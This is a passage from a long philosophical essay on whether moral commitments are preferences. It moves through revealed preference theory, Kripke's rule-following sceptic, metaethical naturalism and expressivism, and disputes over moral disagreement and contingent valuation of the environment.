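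Theriault and Young, in *Not as distinct as you think*, argue that such studies don't support conclusions about morality in general. Suppose an experimenter uses four moral statements and finds average objectivity ratings of 6 each for robbery, racial discrimination and shooting into a crowd, and 2 for abortion. The overall average is 5. If she replaced two of the first three statements with ones about euthanasia and eating meat that also scored 2, the average would fall to 3. Testing a thousand more people would make her average for the original four statements more precise, but she still wouldn't know how people respond to other moral statements.

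To generalise, she has to treat the statements, as well as the participants, as samples from larger populations and allow for the variation within each. Theriault and Young say that standard methods can do this but that psychologists have largely ignored the problem. They leave aside how anyone could draw a random sample of moral statements.

They also object to making participants choose between "true or false" and "opinion", because a moral claim might seem to be partly both. In their own study, participants rated each claim from 1 to 7 on how far it was about facts, about preferences and about morality. Participants gave moral claims significantly higher ratings for preferences than for facts, both for the 24 moral claims that the researchers wrote and for the 22 that they adapted from an existing questionnaire. When participants read the claims in a brain scanner, moral claims produced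 widespread activity in regions associated with thinking about other people's minds. This activity overlapped with the activity for preferences but not for facts.

The ratings are good evidence that many people don't think of moral claims as simply factual. The scans are harder to interpret, because the overlap may reflect what the claims are about rather than the kind of judgement people make. A person reading that it is wrong to betray a friend may think about the friend's feelings, and a person reading about someone else's tastes also thinks about a mind. Neither result decides whether expressivism is true, because people could be mistaken about the nature of their own moral judgements. Theriault and Young agree that people often experience moral demands as coming from outside themselves, but think this varies from claim to claim. They suggest that people experience the wrongness of murder,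 but not of eating meat, as an obligation to be enforced on everyone.

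## Whether behavioural or natural facts can capture normative commitments

In his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone, even children, the same fair price. He may do this because he thinks cheating is wrong, or because honest dealing brings customers back. Kant thought his honesty had moral worth only if he acted from duty. A shopkeeper who acts from duty has a normative commitment, which means he is bound by a standard he accepts and would be at fault by that standard if he cheated. An observer can record his prices, work out what he would charge in other circumstances, and perhaps one day describe everything that happens in his brain. It isn't obvious that any of these descriptions would include the commitment.

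### What the shopkeeper's prices reveal

Suppose Hugo and Edith each sell honey for £3 a jar when they could get £5. Hugo thinks overcharging is wrong, and Edith thinks it is bad for business. According to revealed preference theory, which grew out of Samuelson's 1938 proposal, preferences are simply patterns in choice. On this view, Hugo and Edith have the same preference, and economics offers no further explanation of why they choose as they do.

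Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, distinguish two claims that are both called behaviourism. The first is that economists should test their theories only against people's choices. The second is that preferences are nothing more than those choices. An economist can accept the first claim and still think that choices are evidence of something in the mind, as the term "revealed preference" suggests.

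The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer went further in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), holding that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. "Hugo is honest from duty" and "Hugo is honest from prudence" would then be one theory if both predicted the same prices.

Sometimes observing more choices will distinguish the two motives. If a tourist comes in an hour before her ship leaves and will never be back, Hugo charges her £3 and Edith charges her £5. But this test works only if Edith knows the tourist is leaving. If Edith thinks the tourist writes a guidebook, she will charge £3 as well. Critics of revealed preference theory conclude that nobody can infer preferences from choices without knowing what people believe. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, replies that the theorist needs to appeal to the mind only to determine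 which options the person is choosing between. Edith's option would be "overcharging someone who may write about it", and her preferences among such options could still be patterns in her behaviour.

This is a good reply to the point about beliefs, but it doesn't always help with motives. Suppose Edith believes that God notices every overcharged customer and will punish her for it. She will then be honest with the tourist too, out of fear, and the way she and Hugo treat customers will never reveal the difference in their motives.

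A defender of the theory can say that economists don't need the difference. An economist who wants to know how a tax will affect the price of honey needs to know what shopkeepers charge, whatever their motives. She can also apply the theory to a large company without asking whether it has a mind.

Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, argues that the usual objection, that a pattern can't explain the choices that make it up, relies on a view of explanation that the theorist should reject. On a unificationist view, we explain things by showing that many of them fit a few patterns. If Hugo's prices, his scales and the change he gives all fit one ranking, the ranking unifies them, even if it doesn't cause any of them. This is a fair description of much of economics. But the same ranking fits Edith's choices, so it won't help anyone decide which of them to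 trust with the till.

### The case for mental states in economics

Dietrich and List argue that economists should accept mental states for the same reason that physicists accept electrons. The best theories of economic decisions require preferences and beliefs. Researchers in any normal science provisionally treat what their best theories require as real, unless they have independent reasons to doubt those theories. If economics is a normal science, economists should do the same.

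One might object that theories also use quantities that don't correspond to any particular thing. A demographer may need the average household size, but she doesn't believe that any household has 2.4 people. Dietrich and List can reply that a mental state is, at least in part, whatever plays a certain role. If something in Hugo motivates him and combines with his beliefs to produce his actions, it plays the role of a preference. This reply is persuasive if the model describes how he decides, but less so if it only summarises his choices.

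Real preferences still don't distinguish duty from prudence, because both shopkeepers prefer to charge £3. Dietrich and List offer a further relevant argument, using a version of Sen's dinner guest, who chooses the medium apple from three and the small one from two. She may be following a rule of politeness or seeking approval, and each explanation fits both choices. But the explanations attribute different thoughts to her, so they may predict different answers if we ask her about her choices, and different choices at another dinner. One of them may still be true even though both fit her choices so far. Similarly, archaeologists study broken pots to find out how people lived, although they can't observe those lives.

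Kant thought that people could never be certain of their own motives, because a person may flatter himself that he acts from duty when he is really acting from self-interest. Hugo's sincere answers would then be evidence of his motive, but not proof. This uncertainty doesn't help Gul and Pesendorfer, since Hugo can be mistaken about his motive only if he has one.

### Dispositions that include mistakes

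Hugo's commitment might instead consist in facts about what he would do, such as that he would charge the tourist £3 even if he were short of money and nobody were looking. Philosophers call such facts dispositions. A glass is disposed to break if struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. Dispositions cover far more than the choices Hugo has made and would often distinguish him from Edith, but people are also disposed to make mistakes.

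Saul Kripke developed this problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), starting from an example in arithmetic. Suppose that Hugo has never added a number as large as 57. A customer now buys two things that cost 68p and 57p, and he asks for 125p. A sceptic says he should ask for 5p, because the rule he has followed until now was not addition but "quaddition":

x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

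x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

The suggestion is absurd, but every bill Hugo has ever written fits both rules, so the sceptic asks what fact about him makes it true that he was adding. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that she doesn't dispute that 68 plus 57 is 125. She is asking what makes 125 the right answer for Hugo to give, which depends on what he meant by "plus".

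The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives an objection to the obvious answer, that he was disposed to say 125. It describes Smith, who always forgets to carry and so answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19.

1. Suppose the rule Smith follows consists in his dispositions to answer.
2. He is disposed to answer 28.
3. By his own rule, then, 28 is correct, and the rule must be to add without carrying.
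4. But Smith means to add, and by that rule 28 is wrong.

The same thing happens with moral rules. Suppose that on Saturday evenings, when he is tired, Hugo is disposed to keep the extra money if a customer overpays. If his rule consisted in his dispositions, it would be "be honest except on Saturday evenings", and he would never have broken it. But on Sunday he is ashamed and thinks he has broken a rule that has no such exception.

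Kripke drew a stronger conclusion, that "the relation of meaning and intention to future action is normative, not descriptive". If Hugo means addition, it doesn't follow that he will answer 125, only that he should. Guardo observes in *The Argument from Normativity against Dispositional Analyses of Meaning* that neither Kripke nor his followers set out this argument in full, which he thinks has hurt its reputation. Some philosophers reject its premise. They agree that Smith's answer is incorrect but deny that this alone determines what he ought to do. An arrow can miss a target whether or not the archer had a duty to hit it. The argument from mistakes is not affected by this criticism, because it requires only that some answers are correct and others are not.

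Kripke's argument also applies to preferences that have nothing to do with morality. A man who wants a particular brand of cigar may be disposed to pick up another brand in a dark shop, but he still wants the first brand. The argument is therefore a problem for anyone who identifies preferences with dispositions to choose. It doesn't show that moral commitments have a standard of correctness that preferences lack.

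### The appeal to ideal conditions

A natural reply is to count only what people are disposed to do in good conditions. On Jared Warren's 2020 account, someone means addition if she is stably disposed to give the sum in the overwhelming majority of normal situations. A situation is normal if nothing interferes with her general mental functioning, so she can't be drunk, exhausted or breathing mind-altering chemicals. Her disposition is stable if the proportion of answers other than the sum tends towards zero as the number of questions grows. None of these conditions mentions what she means, so the account doesn't seem circular.

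The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that someone with this disposition may mean addition and be answering correctly, or may mean something like quaddition and be answering incorrectly. Knowing that she is clear-headed doesn't exclude the second possibility unless we already know which rule she is trying to follow. We could exclude it by adding to the definition of a normal situation that she means addition by "plus", but that would assume the fact we were trying to explain.

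Circularity is harder to avoid in the moral case. Rest and sobriety make most people better at arithmetic, but they don't make everyone more honest, and they help some people cheat more skilfully. To get the right result for those people, we would also have to exclude temptation from the ideal conditions. But wanting money is just a motive for a thief who has no objection to theft. It is a temptation for Hugo only because he is committed to something that it might lead him to violate.

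A person's dispositions are also finite, while addition has an answer even for numbers too long for anyone to live to read. Simon Blackburn replied that a glass on Earth is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay before it got there. Paul Boghossian pointed out that the glass could remain the same sort of thing on Alpha Centauri, but that a person would need an enormous brain to handle the longest numbers. With a brain like that, she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that would not show how well she could play as she is.

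David Lewis suggested a different way to exclude quaddition: adding is more natural than quadding, so it is a better candidate for what someone means. Perhaps "be honest" is likewise more natural than "be honest except on Saturday evenings". But some sincere commitments, such as the rules of a religious diet, are full of exceptions, and an interpretation based on naturalness alone would misdescribe the people who hold them.

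Kripke's own solution, on behalf of Wittgenstein, was to stop looking for a fact about the individual. We may say that Smith means addition if his answers agree with ours often enough, and we can then correct him when he forgets to carry. A community can correct Hugo's lapses in the same way. The case of a reformer who thinks the whole town has misunderstood what honesty requires is less clear, because she claims to follow the rule better than the people who taught it to her.

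### Brandom's umbrella, necktie and gossip

Even if the facts about Hugo did settle which rule he accepts, we might want to know how the rule gives him a reason to act. Many philosophers think that it does so only through a desire. Brandom (1998), in *Action, Norms, and Practical Reasoning*, tests this idea on three short pieces of reasoning:

- Only opening my umbrella will keep me dry, so I shall open my umbrella.
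- I am a bank employee going to work, so I shall wear a necktie.
- Passing on this gossip would hurt someone and do no good, so I shall keep it to myself.

A follower of Hume would say that each of these inferences omits a premise about the speaker's desires, such as a desire to stay dry, to meet the bank's requirements, or to avoid hurting people for no reason. Brandom thinks they are complete. He compares them to "It is raining, so the streets will be wet", which is a good inference because of what rain and streets are like.

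The Humean can reply that the umbrella inference would fail if the speaker wanted to sing and dance in the rain. Brandom agrees that a contrary desire would defeat the inference, but denies that the absence of that desire was a hidden premise. Similarly, if I strike a dry, well-made match, it will light. It won't light in a very strong electromagnetic field, but it will if a Faraday cage shields it, and it won't, even with the cage, if there is no oxygen in the room. Nobody could list every such condition in advance, so the original inference can't have depended on a complete list.

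According to Brandom, words such as "prefer", "obliged" and "ought" express our acceptance of patterns of inference, much as "if" allows us to state that one thing follows from another. The three patterns differ in whom they apply to:

| Inference | Kind of "ought" | Who has the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | prudential | anyone who wants to stay dry |
| Necktie | institutional | anyone who works at the bank |
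| Gossip | unconditional | anyone |

Someone who accepts the umbrella inference for a person should also accept that she has reason to stand under an awning or stay in the car, if that is the only way to keep dry. The necktie inference doesn't extend to other actions in this way. If the employee must also comb his hair, that is because the bank has another rule. The necktie inference holds even if he doesn't care about the dress code or has forgotten that he works there. He could escape it by resigning, but nobody can escape the gossip inference that way.

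If we add a desire to each inference, these differences disappear, because all three reasons would lapse as soon as the speaker stopped wanting the relevant thing. A preference theorist can restore some of the differences, as she could for the engineer, by extending the speaker's present desire to futures in which he has lost it. But he would still have no reason if he had never cared at all, and Brandom's unconditional "ought" would apply to him even then.

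Brandom's argument opposes the view that a desire must have come first. It doesn't refute Hausman, who defines a preference as the ranking a person reaches after taking everything into account. Hausman can accept that the employee reasoned from his job to his necktie without mentioning a desire, and still record that he preferred to wear it. Brandom's argument also explains what people do when they accept an unconditional "ought", but it doesn't show that any such "ought" is justified. A man who reasons "He insulted my brother, so I shall fight him" may think that the inference is good for everybody, whether or not it is.

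### Describing a norm and endorsing it

An anthropologist might write that in a certain town a man must fight anyone who insults his brother. She is describing a norm that the townspeople accept, and her report can be true even if she thinks the norm is stupid. If a townsman says the same words to his son, he is endorsing the norm. Brandom describes this as the difference between attributing a commitment to someone else and undertaking it oneself.

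Some arguments about commitments do not depend on the difference between describing a standard and endorsing it. A swindler who despises honesty could correctly judge whether the shopkeeper acts from duty, because that is a question about the shopkeeper. Likewise, a person who thinks sums are a waste of time can agree that Smith made a mistake by his own rule. Both judgements only describe a standard that somebody accepts. Saying that the shopkeeper is right to be honest, or that he ought to be, is different, because no account of his mind, however complete, would commit us to that. The best-known arguments against naturalism, the view that moral facts are natural facts, are about claims of this second sort.

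### Moore's open question and Parfit's objection

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore argued that nobody could define "good" in natural terms, for example as "what we prefer".

1. If the two expressions meant the same, asking whether what we prefer is good would be like asking whether what we prefer is what we prefer.
2. But anyone who understands the words can sensibly wonder whether what we prefer is good.
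3. So the two expressions don't mean the same.

Moore thought the argument would work for any other natural definition, and concluded that goodness was a simple, non-natural property. The conclusion doesn't follow. People could once sensibly wonder whether water was H₂O, and they couldn't have settled it by reflecting on the word "water", but water is H₂O. Perhaps "good" and some natural expression also differ in meaning but name the same property.

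Derek Parfit argued against this reply in the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011). Suppose your hotel is on fire and you can save your life only by jumping into a canal. A naturalist might say that the fact that you ought to jump is just the fact that jumping would best fulfil your informed desires. Parfit's "normativity objection" is that these are too different in kind to be the same fact, because the first is about what you have reason to do and the second is about what would result from your jumping.

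Parfit also thought that comparisons with science were misleading. Before anyone knew what heat was, people thought of it as whatever property makes things melt and feel hot. This idea left a gap, which scientists filled by discovering that the property is the energy of moving molecules. Parfit denied that the idea of what we ought to do has such a gap.

His objection is powerful if one already feels that the two kinds of fact are far apart. A naturalist may answer that the feeling shows only that we think about them in very different ways. Someone who had never heard of molecules might be equally sure that heat couldn't be a kind of motion.

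### Railton's better-informed traveller

Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) shows how a naturalist might fill the gap. In Railton's example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill in a foreign country and longs for a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated or that milk will make him feel worse. Lonnie-Plus is an imagined version of Lonnie who knows everything about Lonnie's body and circumstances and makes no errors in reasoning. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids instead. In Railton's view, what is good for a person is what such an improved version of himself would want him to want.

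Under this theory, unlike one based on actual preferences, a person can be wrong about his own good. A natural fact explains the mistake, since water would help Lonnie because he is dehydrated. Railton then extends the idea to morality. Roughly, an act is right if it would be rational from a social point of view that gives equal weight to the interests of everyone affected and is fully informed about them. He suggests that this sort of rightness has observable effects. For example, a society that ignores the interests of a large group may face unrest until it changes.

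Railton proposes that we revise the terms "good" and "right" rather than report what people already mean by them, and that we judge the revision by how much it explains. This deals with the open question, because people can question a revised definition without showing that it is a bad one. But Parfit can still say that what Lonnie-Plus would want is just another fact about somebody's wants. The objection is more convincing for the social point of view than for the glass of milk. Lonnie will probably care what Lonnie-Plus would tell him, but Edith may understand that overcharging is irrational from the social point of view and still ask why that should matter to her. Railton accepts that she might have no reason to care, though on his account her act is still wrong. Parfit thought that if an act is wrong, that fact must guarantee her a reason to avoid it.

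### Jackson on properties that never come apart

Frank Jackson's argument in *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998) doesn't depend on choosing a particular natural property. It begins with a principle that most opponents of naturalism accept: if two acts and the worlds in which they take place are exactly alike in every descriptive respect, one act can't be right and the other wrong.

1. Take every right act in every possible world, and write a complete description of each act and its world in purely descriptive terms.
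2. By the principle, any act that fits one of these descriptions is right.
3. Join all the descriptions with "or", and call the result D. Necessarily, an act is right if and only if it is D.
4. Properties that necessarily belong to the same things are identical.
5. So being right is the same property as being D, which is a descriptive property.

Critics usually reject the fourth step. Every equilateral triangle is equiangular, and vice versa, but having equal sides seems to be a different property from having equal angles. Parfit gave the example of being the only even prime number, which he said is not the same as being the positive square root of four, although only the number two could be either. Jackson replies that in such cases we have two ways of representing a single property.

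The argument may depend on what we mean by "property". Jackson is right if a property is just a way of sorting all possible things, since "right" and D sort acts identically. But sorting isn't enough if properties must also reflect what makes an act right. The two versions of egoism that Dietrich and List discussed, for example, give the same verdict on every act but different reasons for it. Jackson's conclusion is also modest. D is infinitely long, and nobody could write it without first knowing which acts are right, so utilitarians and Kantians could both accept his argument and still disagree about the same cases.

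### Yudkowsky's fixed standard

Yudkowsky gave his own answer to the two dialogues about Subhan and Obert in a series of posts from the summer of 2008, including *The Meaning of Right* and *Inseparably Right*. He agreed with Subhan that nothing moves people to be moral except what is in their brains, but he didn't think it followed that "right" means "whatever I prefer". On his view, the word names a particular standard, which includes things like life, happiness and fairness, along with the ways we reason about them. A brain applies this standard, but the standard doesn't refer to the brain, just as the sum of two and three isn't about the calculator that works it out.

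This explains why a pill couldn't make murder right. Let S be the standard that Hugo uses now and T the one he would use after taking a pill that made him want to kill. When he says now that murder would still be wrong, he means wrong by S, which is true. After the pill he might say "Murder is right", meaning that it satisfies T. He would have changed the meaning of "right", as we would change the meaning of "leg" if we all started calling a dog's tail a leg, but murder would still be wrong by S.

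Yudkowsky also holds that the justification for a personal preference, unlike that for most moral values, depends on the state of mind of the person who has it. A LessWrong reader was not sure that this is true of preferences for ice cream. To persuade you to try rocky road, he would tell you that it contains walnuts, without adding that you like walnuts. But his argument still depends on your liking them, just as the engineer's reason for ordering strawberry depended on her tastes.

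The view has an awkward consequence when beings have different standards. Yudkowsky imagines the Pebblesorters, who care only about sorting pebbles into heaps of the correct size, which turns out to mean a prime number. They would condemn a heap of eight, and we would condemn anyone who let a child drown in order to break one up. In his view, we aren't disagreeing with them, because they are asking what is prime and we are asking what is right. Letting the child drown would be wrong, but the Pebblesorters can say just as truly that saving the child and leaving the heap would be incorrect by their standard. This will disappoint anyone who hoped that morality would have authority over the Pebblesorters too. Yudkowsky would reply that the child's life can matter without such authority.

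Among human beings, the view depends on how much their standards have in common. If Leila and her brother use "right" for different standards, they are talking past each other about bullfighting. Yudkowsky thinks people's standards overlap a great deal once we correct for errors and ignorance. But correcting for errors raises Kripke's problem again, because we need to know which of a person's judgements are errors by her own standard and which show that her standard is not quite what we thought.

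### Gibbard on judging and planning

Gibbard accepts much of what both Moore and the naturalists say. In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), he argues that to judge that one ought to do something is, in effect, to plan to do it. The judging is a natural event whose causes psychologists can study, but its content is a plan, which doesn't describe anything. When Hugo concludes that he ought to charge the tourist £3, he has settled what to do. If Edith thinks he ought to have charged £5, she has a plan for what to do in his position, and her plan conflicts with his even if she and Hugo agree on every fact about the tourist.

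This gives Moore's open question a simple explanation. Hugo can know everything that will happen if he overcharges and still have to decide whether to do it, because knowing what will happen is different from deciding what to do. Gibbard can still agree with Jackson about properties. Anyone with a complete plan for life would have to pick out what to do in each situation by features she could recognise, and those features make up a natural property. If she plans always to do what produces the most happiness, she must think that being what one ought to do consists in producing the most happiness. Someone with a different plan will think it consists in something else.

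A plan in this sense is close to a preference, but it can cover situations in which the planner's wants have changed. Hugo can plan today not to cheat even if he later wants to, as Ulysses planned to stay on his ship however much he might want to join the Sirens. An economist can include this plan in a description of Hugo's preferences without planning anything herself. If she adds that he is right, she is also endorsing his plan. Gibbard can therefore explain how a complete natural description of a commitment might still leave out the endorsement, because endorsing is a different act from describing.

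Gibbard's theory faces its hardest problem in *Meaning and Normativity* (2012), where he extended it to claims about what people mean. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, Glenn says "Let's write a fugue!" The problem is to explain what makes this a plan to write a fugue and not a plan to write a fugue before a certain date and a novel afterwards. An expressivist about meaning can't assume that there are facts about what people plan as easily as an expressivist about morality can, because the content of a plan is a matter of meaning. Anandi Hattiangadi argued in 2018 that Gibbard needs the very facts his theory does without.

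Gibbard replied that if being good consists in being pleasurable, then goodness consists in a natural property, although the claim that it does is ethical, not scientific. Meaning might likewise consist in a natural property, even though saying so would express a plan about how to use words. This shows that meaning can have a natural basis while claims about it are normative, but it doesn't identify the natural property that makes Glenn's plan a plan for a fugue, and Kripke's objections to dispositions apply to the most obvious candidate. Gibbard's account of moral judgement is safer on its own, since he can explain what it is to think that overcharging is wrong and leave others to explain how thoughts and plans get their content.

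## Treating moral claims as preferences in disputes, public policy and AI training

An economist can record Hugo's plan never to overcharge without endorsing it, but other people may have to respond to his moral opinion about overcharging. A friend who disagrees has to decide whether to give way, and an official who surveys the town has to decide how much his answer counts. They may act differently if they treat his opinion as just another preference.

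### When fairness calls for a coin toss

The philosopher David Enoch argues that moral disagreement can't be a clash of preferences, because fairness requires different things in the two cases. He set out the argument in *How Objectivity Matters* and developed it in *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011). Suppose two friends want to spend the afternoon together, but one would rather see a film and the other play tennis. They ought to toss a coin or take turns, and it would be wrong for either to insist. Enoch calls this principle Impartiality. But if they disagree about the shortest route to the cinema, the one who is right and has better evidence needn't toss a coin.

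Now suppose they have to test a drug. One of them favours a cheap method that causes dogs serious pain and sees nothing wrong with it. The other thinks it is wrong and wants to pay for a method that doesn't use animals. Enoch thinks that she may stand her ground, as she could about the route. He uses this against a deliberately crude form of subjectivism:

1. Suppose that moral judgements merely report preferences, like the preference for tennis.
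2. Then the dispute about the dogs is a conflict of preferences.
3. In a conflict of preferences, people ought to accept an impartial solution and may not insist.
4. So the friend who objects to hurting the dogs may not insist.
5. But she may.
6. So moral judgements don't merely report preferences.

The third and fifth steps are moral claims, so Enoch is using a view about how we should treat each other as evidence of what moral judgements are. He needs only some moral disputes in which a person may insist on her view, although she would have had to compromise over a mere preference. He doesn't claim that people may always insist on moral or factual matters. Two people who disagree about a fact may have to compromise when neither has better evidence, or when insisting would do serious harm.

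A subtler subjectivist can say that moral preferences deserve special treatment. Enoch accepts that this reply is consistent but objects that it restates the difference without explaining it. Someone who believes in objective moral truths can explain why the dispute about the dogs resembles the dispute about the route, since one person is right in each.

Manne and Sobel, in *Disagreeing about How to Disagree*, doubt that fairness generally requires people to compromise over preferences. If you own two watches and I want both, you don't owe me one. If I would like more stars in the sky and you like it as it is, neither of us has to become indifferent. Friends who disagree about how to spend an afternoon should compromise because they most want to spend it together. A moral dispute can also call for compromise when people need to act together. Suppose two people can save a child only by acting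 together, and each thinks a different method would be slightly better morally. If they can't persuade each other, they should toss a coin.

Manne and Sobel propose that people may stand their ground when it is important enough that they get their way, whatever kind of disagreement they are having. To test this, they compare disputes about preferences with moral disputes in which about as much is at stake:

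| What is at stake | Clash of preferences | Moral disagreement | May someone insist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An afternoon | One friend wants to see a film, the other to play tennis | One thinks they should volunteer at a film society, the other that they should teach tennis to troubled teenagers | No, in both cases |
| A dog's pain | One wants to torture a dog, though he agrees that it is wrong | One thinks hurting dogs is permissible | Yes, in both cases |
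| A shared dinner | Jill finds shrimp disgusting | Jill thinks eating shrimp is wrong | Yes, in both cases |

In the shrimp cases, Jill's husband Jack wants to eat shrimp exactly as much as she wants not to. Manne and Sobel think she may still refuse, because a veto over what we eat matters more than being able to eat whatever we like. So by importance they mean something other than strength of preference.

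Enoch replies to Manne and Sobel in *In defense of Taking Morality Seriously* (2014). Mancuso reports in *Enoch's "Taking-Morality-Seriously Thought" Unpacked and at Work in the Argument from Impartiality* (2017) that Enoch thinks the contrast needs an explanation even if it survives only in a small class of cases. Enoch has also offered a case that he thinks importance can't explain. The only two doctors in a town are both grieving, and neither wants to work. Time off matters a great deal to each, but they should still share the shifts. Manne and Sobel answer that the patients matter even more, and that if the two were hospital clowns, they might both be entitled to stay at home.

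Enoch is right that even a few clear cases would need explaining. But to find them, he has to set aside differences in importance, the harm of failing to coordinate and the damage that insisting does to a friendship. Mancuso objects that the more of these factors Enoch removes, the greater the risk that he is selecting cases to suit his explanation. The volunteers are a particular problem for Enoch because their disagreement is moral, yet insisting seems as unreasonable as it would about tennis. His argument still works against the crude view that moral judgements only report preferences. A dog's pain seems important whether or not anyone minds it, and someone who holds the crude view may have no way to say so.

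In *On Standing One's Ground*, Sinclair (2014) defends expressivism by distinguishing mere preferences from what he calls serious negotiating concerns. A person endorses such a concern on reflection, resists losing it, considers it very important, and tries to bring others to share it. Sinclair imagines two nations that claim the same small island in a river. No fact settles which has the better claim, but the island is central to both nations' sense of who they are, so neither has to toss a coin for it. He thinks the friend who wants to protect the dogs may refuse to toss a coin for the same sort of reason.

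This explains why she may insist, but it also permits her opponent to insist if he cares as deeply about his experiment. Many people will think that only she may insist. Sinclair could agree and condemn the opponent's concern as cruel, as expressivism allows. But then the cruelty, rather than the depth of either friend's concern, explains why only she may insist.

### Persuasion and manipulation

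Alasdair MacIntyre thought that treating moral claims as preferences also changes how people argue. In *After Virtue* (1981), he attacked emotivism, which he defined as the doctrine that moral judgements are nothing but expressions of preference, attitude or feeling. He claimed that emotivism erases any genuine distinction between manipulative and non-manipulative relations between people.

Suppose Leila wants her brother to stop defending bullfighting. In MacIntyre's view, she treats him as an end if she offers what she thinks are good reasons and leaves him to judge them, and as a means if she uses whatever influence will work. Offering reasons for him to judge assumes that he can do so by standards that don't depend on what either of them feels. If emotivism is true, there are no such standards. Giving reasons is then just another way to change his feelings, and she can choose between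 reasons and tears by which works better.

The emotivist Stevenson had already called a method of changing someone's attitudes rational if it works by changing their beliefs, and persuasive if it relies on the emotional effect of words, tone or gesture. Leila uses the first when she tells her brother how long a bull takes to die and the second when she lets her voice break. But this isn't quite MacIntyre's distinction. A lie about the bull would be manipulative even though it works by changing her brother's beliefs, whereas her voice might break because she is honestly upset.

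An expressivist has a better reply. She can disapprove of lying, of exploiting someone's exhaustion, and of any influence that would stop working if the other person noticed it. Like her disapproval of cruelty, this is a moral attitude that she can defend with reasons. MacIntyre could object that it is just another preference, which a manipulator won't share. But a manipulator who believes in objective moral truths may not care about them either. So his argument works against people who think moral language is only a tool for influencing others, but not against everyone who explains moral judgements by attitudes.

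MacIntyre also criticised the manager who takes an organisation's ends as given and looks only for effective means. Economists who advise governments often describe their work in similar terms, since they take people's preferences as given and try to satisfy them.

### Harsanyi on personal and ethical preferences

Of the two orderings that Harsanyi gave each person, he thought that only her ethical preferences expressed her moral judgements. In a 1955 paper, he explained that she has these preferences only when she makes herself think impartially. To find them, she imagines having an equal chance of being anyone the policy affects, with that person's tastes and circumstances. If she satisfies the conditions of expected utility theory, she then ranks policies by average utility:

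W = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

Suppose three people live beside a marsh, and Mina would profit from draining it.

| | Mina | Otto | Pia | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drain the marsh | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Keep the marsh | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Mina personally prefers to drain the marsh, by 8 to 5, but her ethical preference is to keep it, by 5 to 4. For Harsanyi, a moral judgement is still a preference, but we won't discover it by asking Mina what she would like for herself.

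Taking the average requires us to compare utilities between people, which we can't do from their choices alone. Harsanyi thought that we make these comparisons by imagining ourselves in other people's places. The numbers also have to measure what each policy does for each person. If Otto never visits the marsh but thinks it would be wrong to destroy it, adding 3 to his column for that conviction would treat his moral judgement as a benefit to him. In later work, Harsanyi also excluded spiteful and sadistic preferences from the calculation. That seems reasonable, but it requires a judgement about which preferences deserve to count, and we can't derive that judgement from the preferences alone.

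### Sagoff on citizens and consumers

The philosopher Mark Sagoff thinks economists make the mistake about Otto whenever they put a price on people's environmental convictions. In *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), he distinguished what people want as consumers from what they judge right as citizens. He once asked his students about Disney's plan to build a ski resort in Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Few would have visited the wilderness, and many more would have gone to the resort, but nearly all condemned the plan.

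A price can show how much a consumer wants something, but Sagoff calls it a category mistake to ask a citizen how much she would pay for her judgement to prevail, because we should assess a judgement by the reasons for it. Similarly, a court doesn't determine whether a defendant is guilty by asking each side what it would pay for the verdict it wants.

The students' answers fit a preference ordering. A student can rank "no resort" first, "a resort, and I ski there" second, and "a resort, and I stay at home" third. She will then oppose the plan but go skiing if the resort is built. In Hausman's sense of the word, this total ranking is her preference, so an economist can correctly say that she prefers the valley without a resort. He makes a mistake when he treats the amount she would pay to prevent the resort as a measure of how much better off she would be without it.

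### How to count a refusal

To value things that nobody sells, economists often use a survey method called contingent valuation, in which they ask people what they would pay. Suppose a town of 1,000 households must decide whether to keep its marsh, and an analyst asks ten of them how much extra tax they would pay each year to save it. Eight name a price: £0, £10, £10, £20, £30, £30, £40 and £60, which add up to £200. The ninth says that nature isn't for sale. The tenth says that the developers should pay. The total depends on how the analyst codes these last two answers:

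| Coding of the two refusals | Average per household | Total for the town |
|---|---|---|
| Count each as £0 | £20 | £20,000 |
| Leave them out | £25 | £25,000 |
| Count each as £60, the highest price named | £32 | £32,000 |

If keeping the marsh costs £22,000 a year, the same answers support draining it under the first coding and keeping it under the other two.

Analysts call such refusals protest responses and often leave them out. In effect, they assume that people who refuse would have paid the average, although someone who says that nature isn't for sale probably cares more about the marsh than most. Counting her answer as £0 is worse, because it treats her like the household that doesn't care whether the marsh survives. Using the highest price gives her conviction more weight, but the analyst has made up the figure.

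In 1993, a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow advised the US government on surveys that ask people what they would pay to protect nature. It recommended letting people decline to answer and asking them to explain their answers. Those explanations could help an analyst distinguish an objection to pricing nature from an objection to who pays, but the analyst still wouldn't know what dollar value to record.

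The analyst could instead ask how much compensation each household would need to accept the loss of the marsh. The ninth household might say that no sum would be enough. If the analyst took this literally, the total would be infinite, and a single household could block any project. But in experiments, people have given up supposedly absolute values after thinking of counterexamples, which suggests that he shouldn't always take such answers literally.

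Even when people do name a price, it may not rise with the quantity on offer. William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. A consumer would normally pay more for a hundred times as much of something she wanted. Respondents may have been expressing their concern about the birds, as Sagoff would expect, though they may also have found the numbers hard to picture.

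Economists reply that budgets force trade-offs whether or not anyone is willing to name a price. If the town spends £22,000 on the marsh, it can't spend that money on a nurse. Its decisions also imply prices, and comparing them can expose waste. Suppose the town turns down a plan to protect ten pairs of a rare bird elsewhere for £5,000, or £500 a pair, and then pays £22,000 to protect 11 pairs at the marsh, or £2,000 a pair. Unless the two sites differ in some other important way, it could have protected nearly as many birds for much less.

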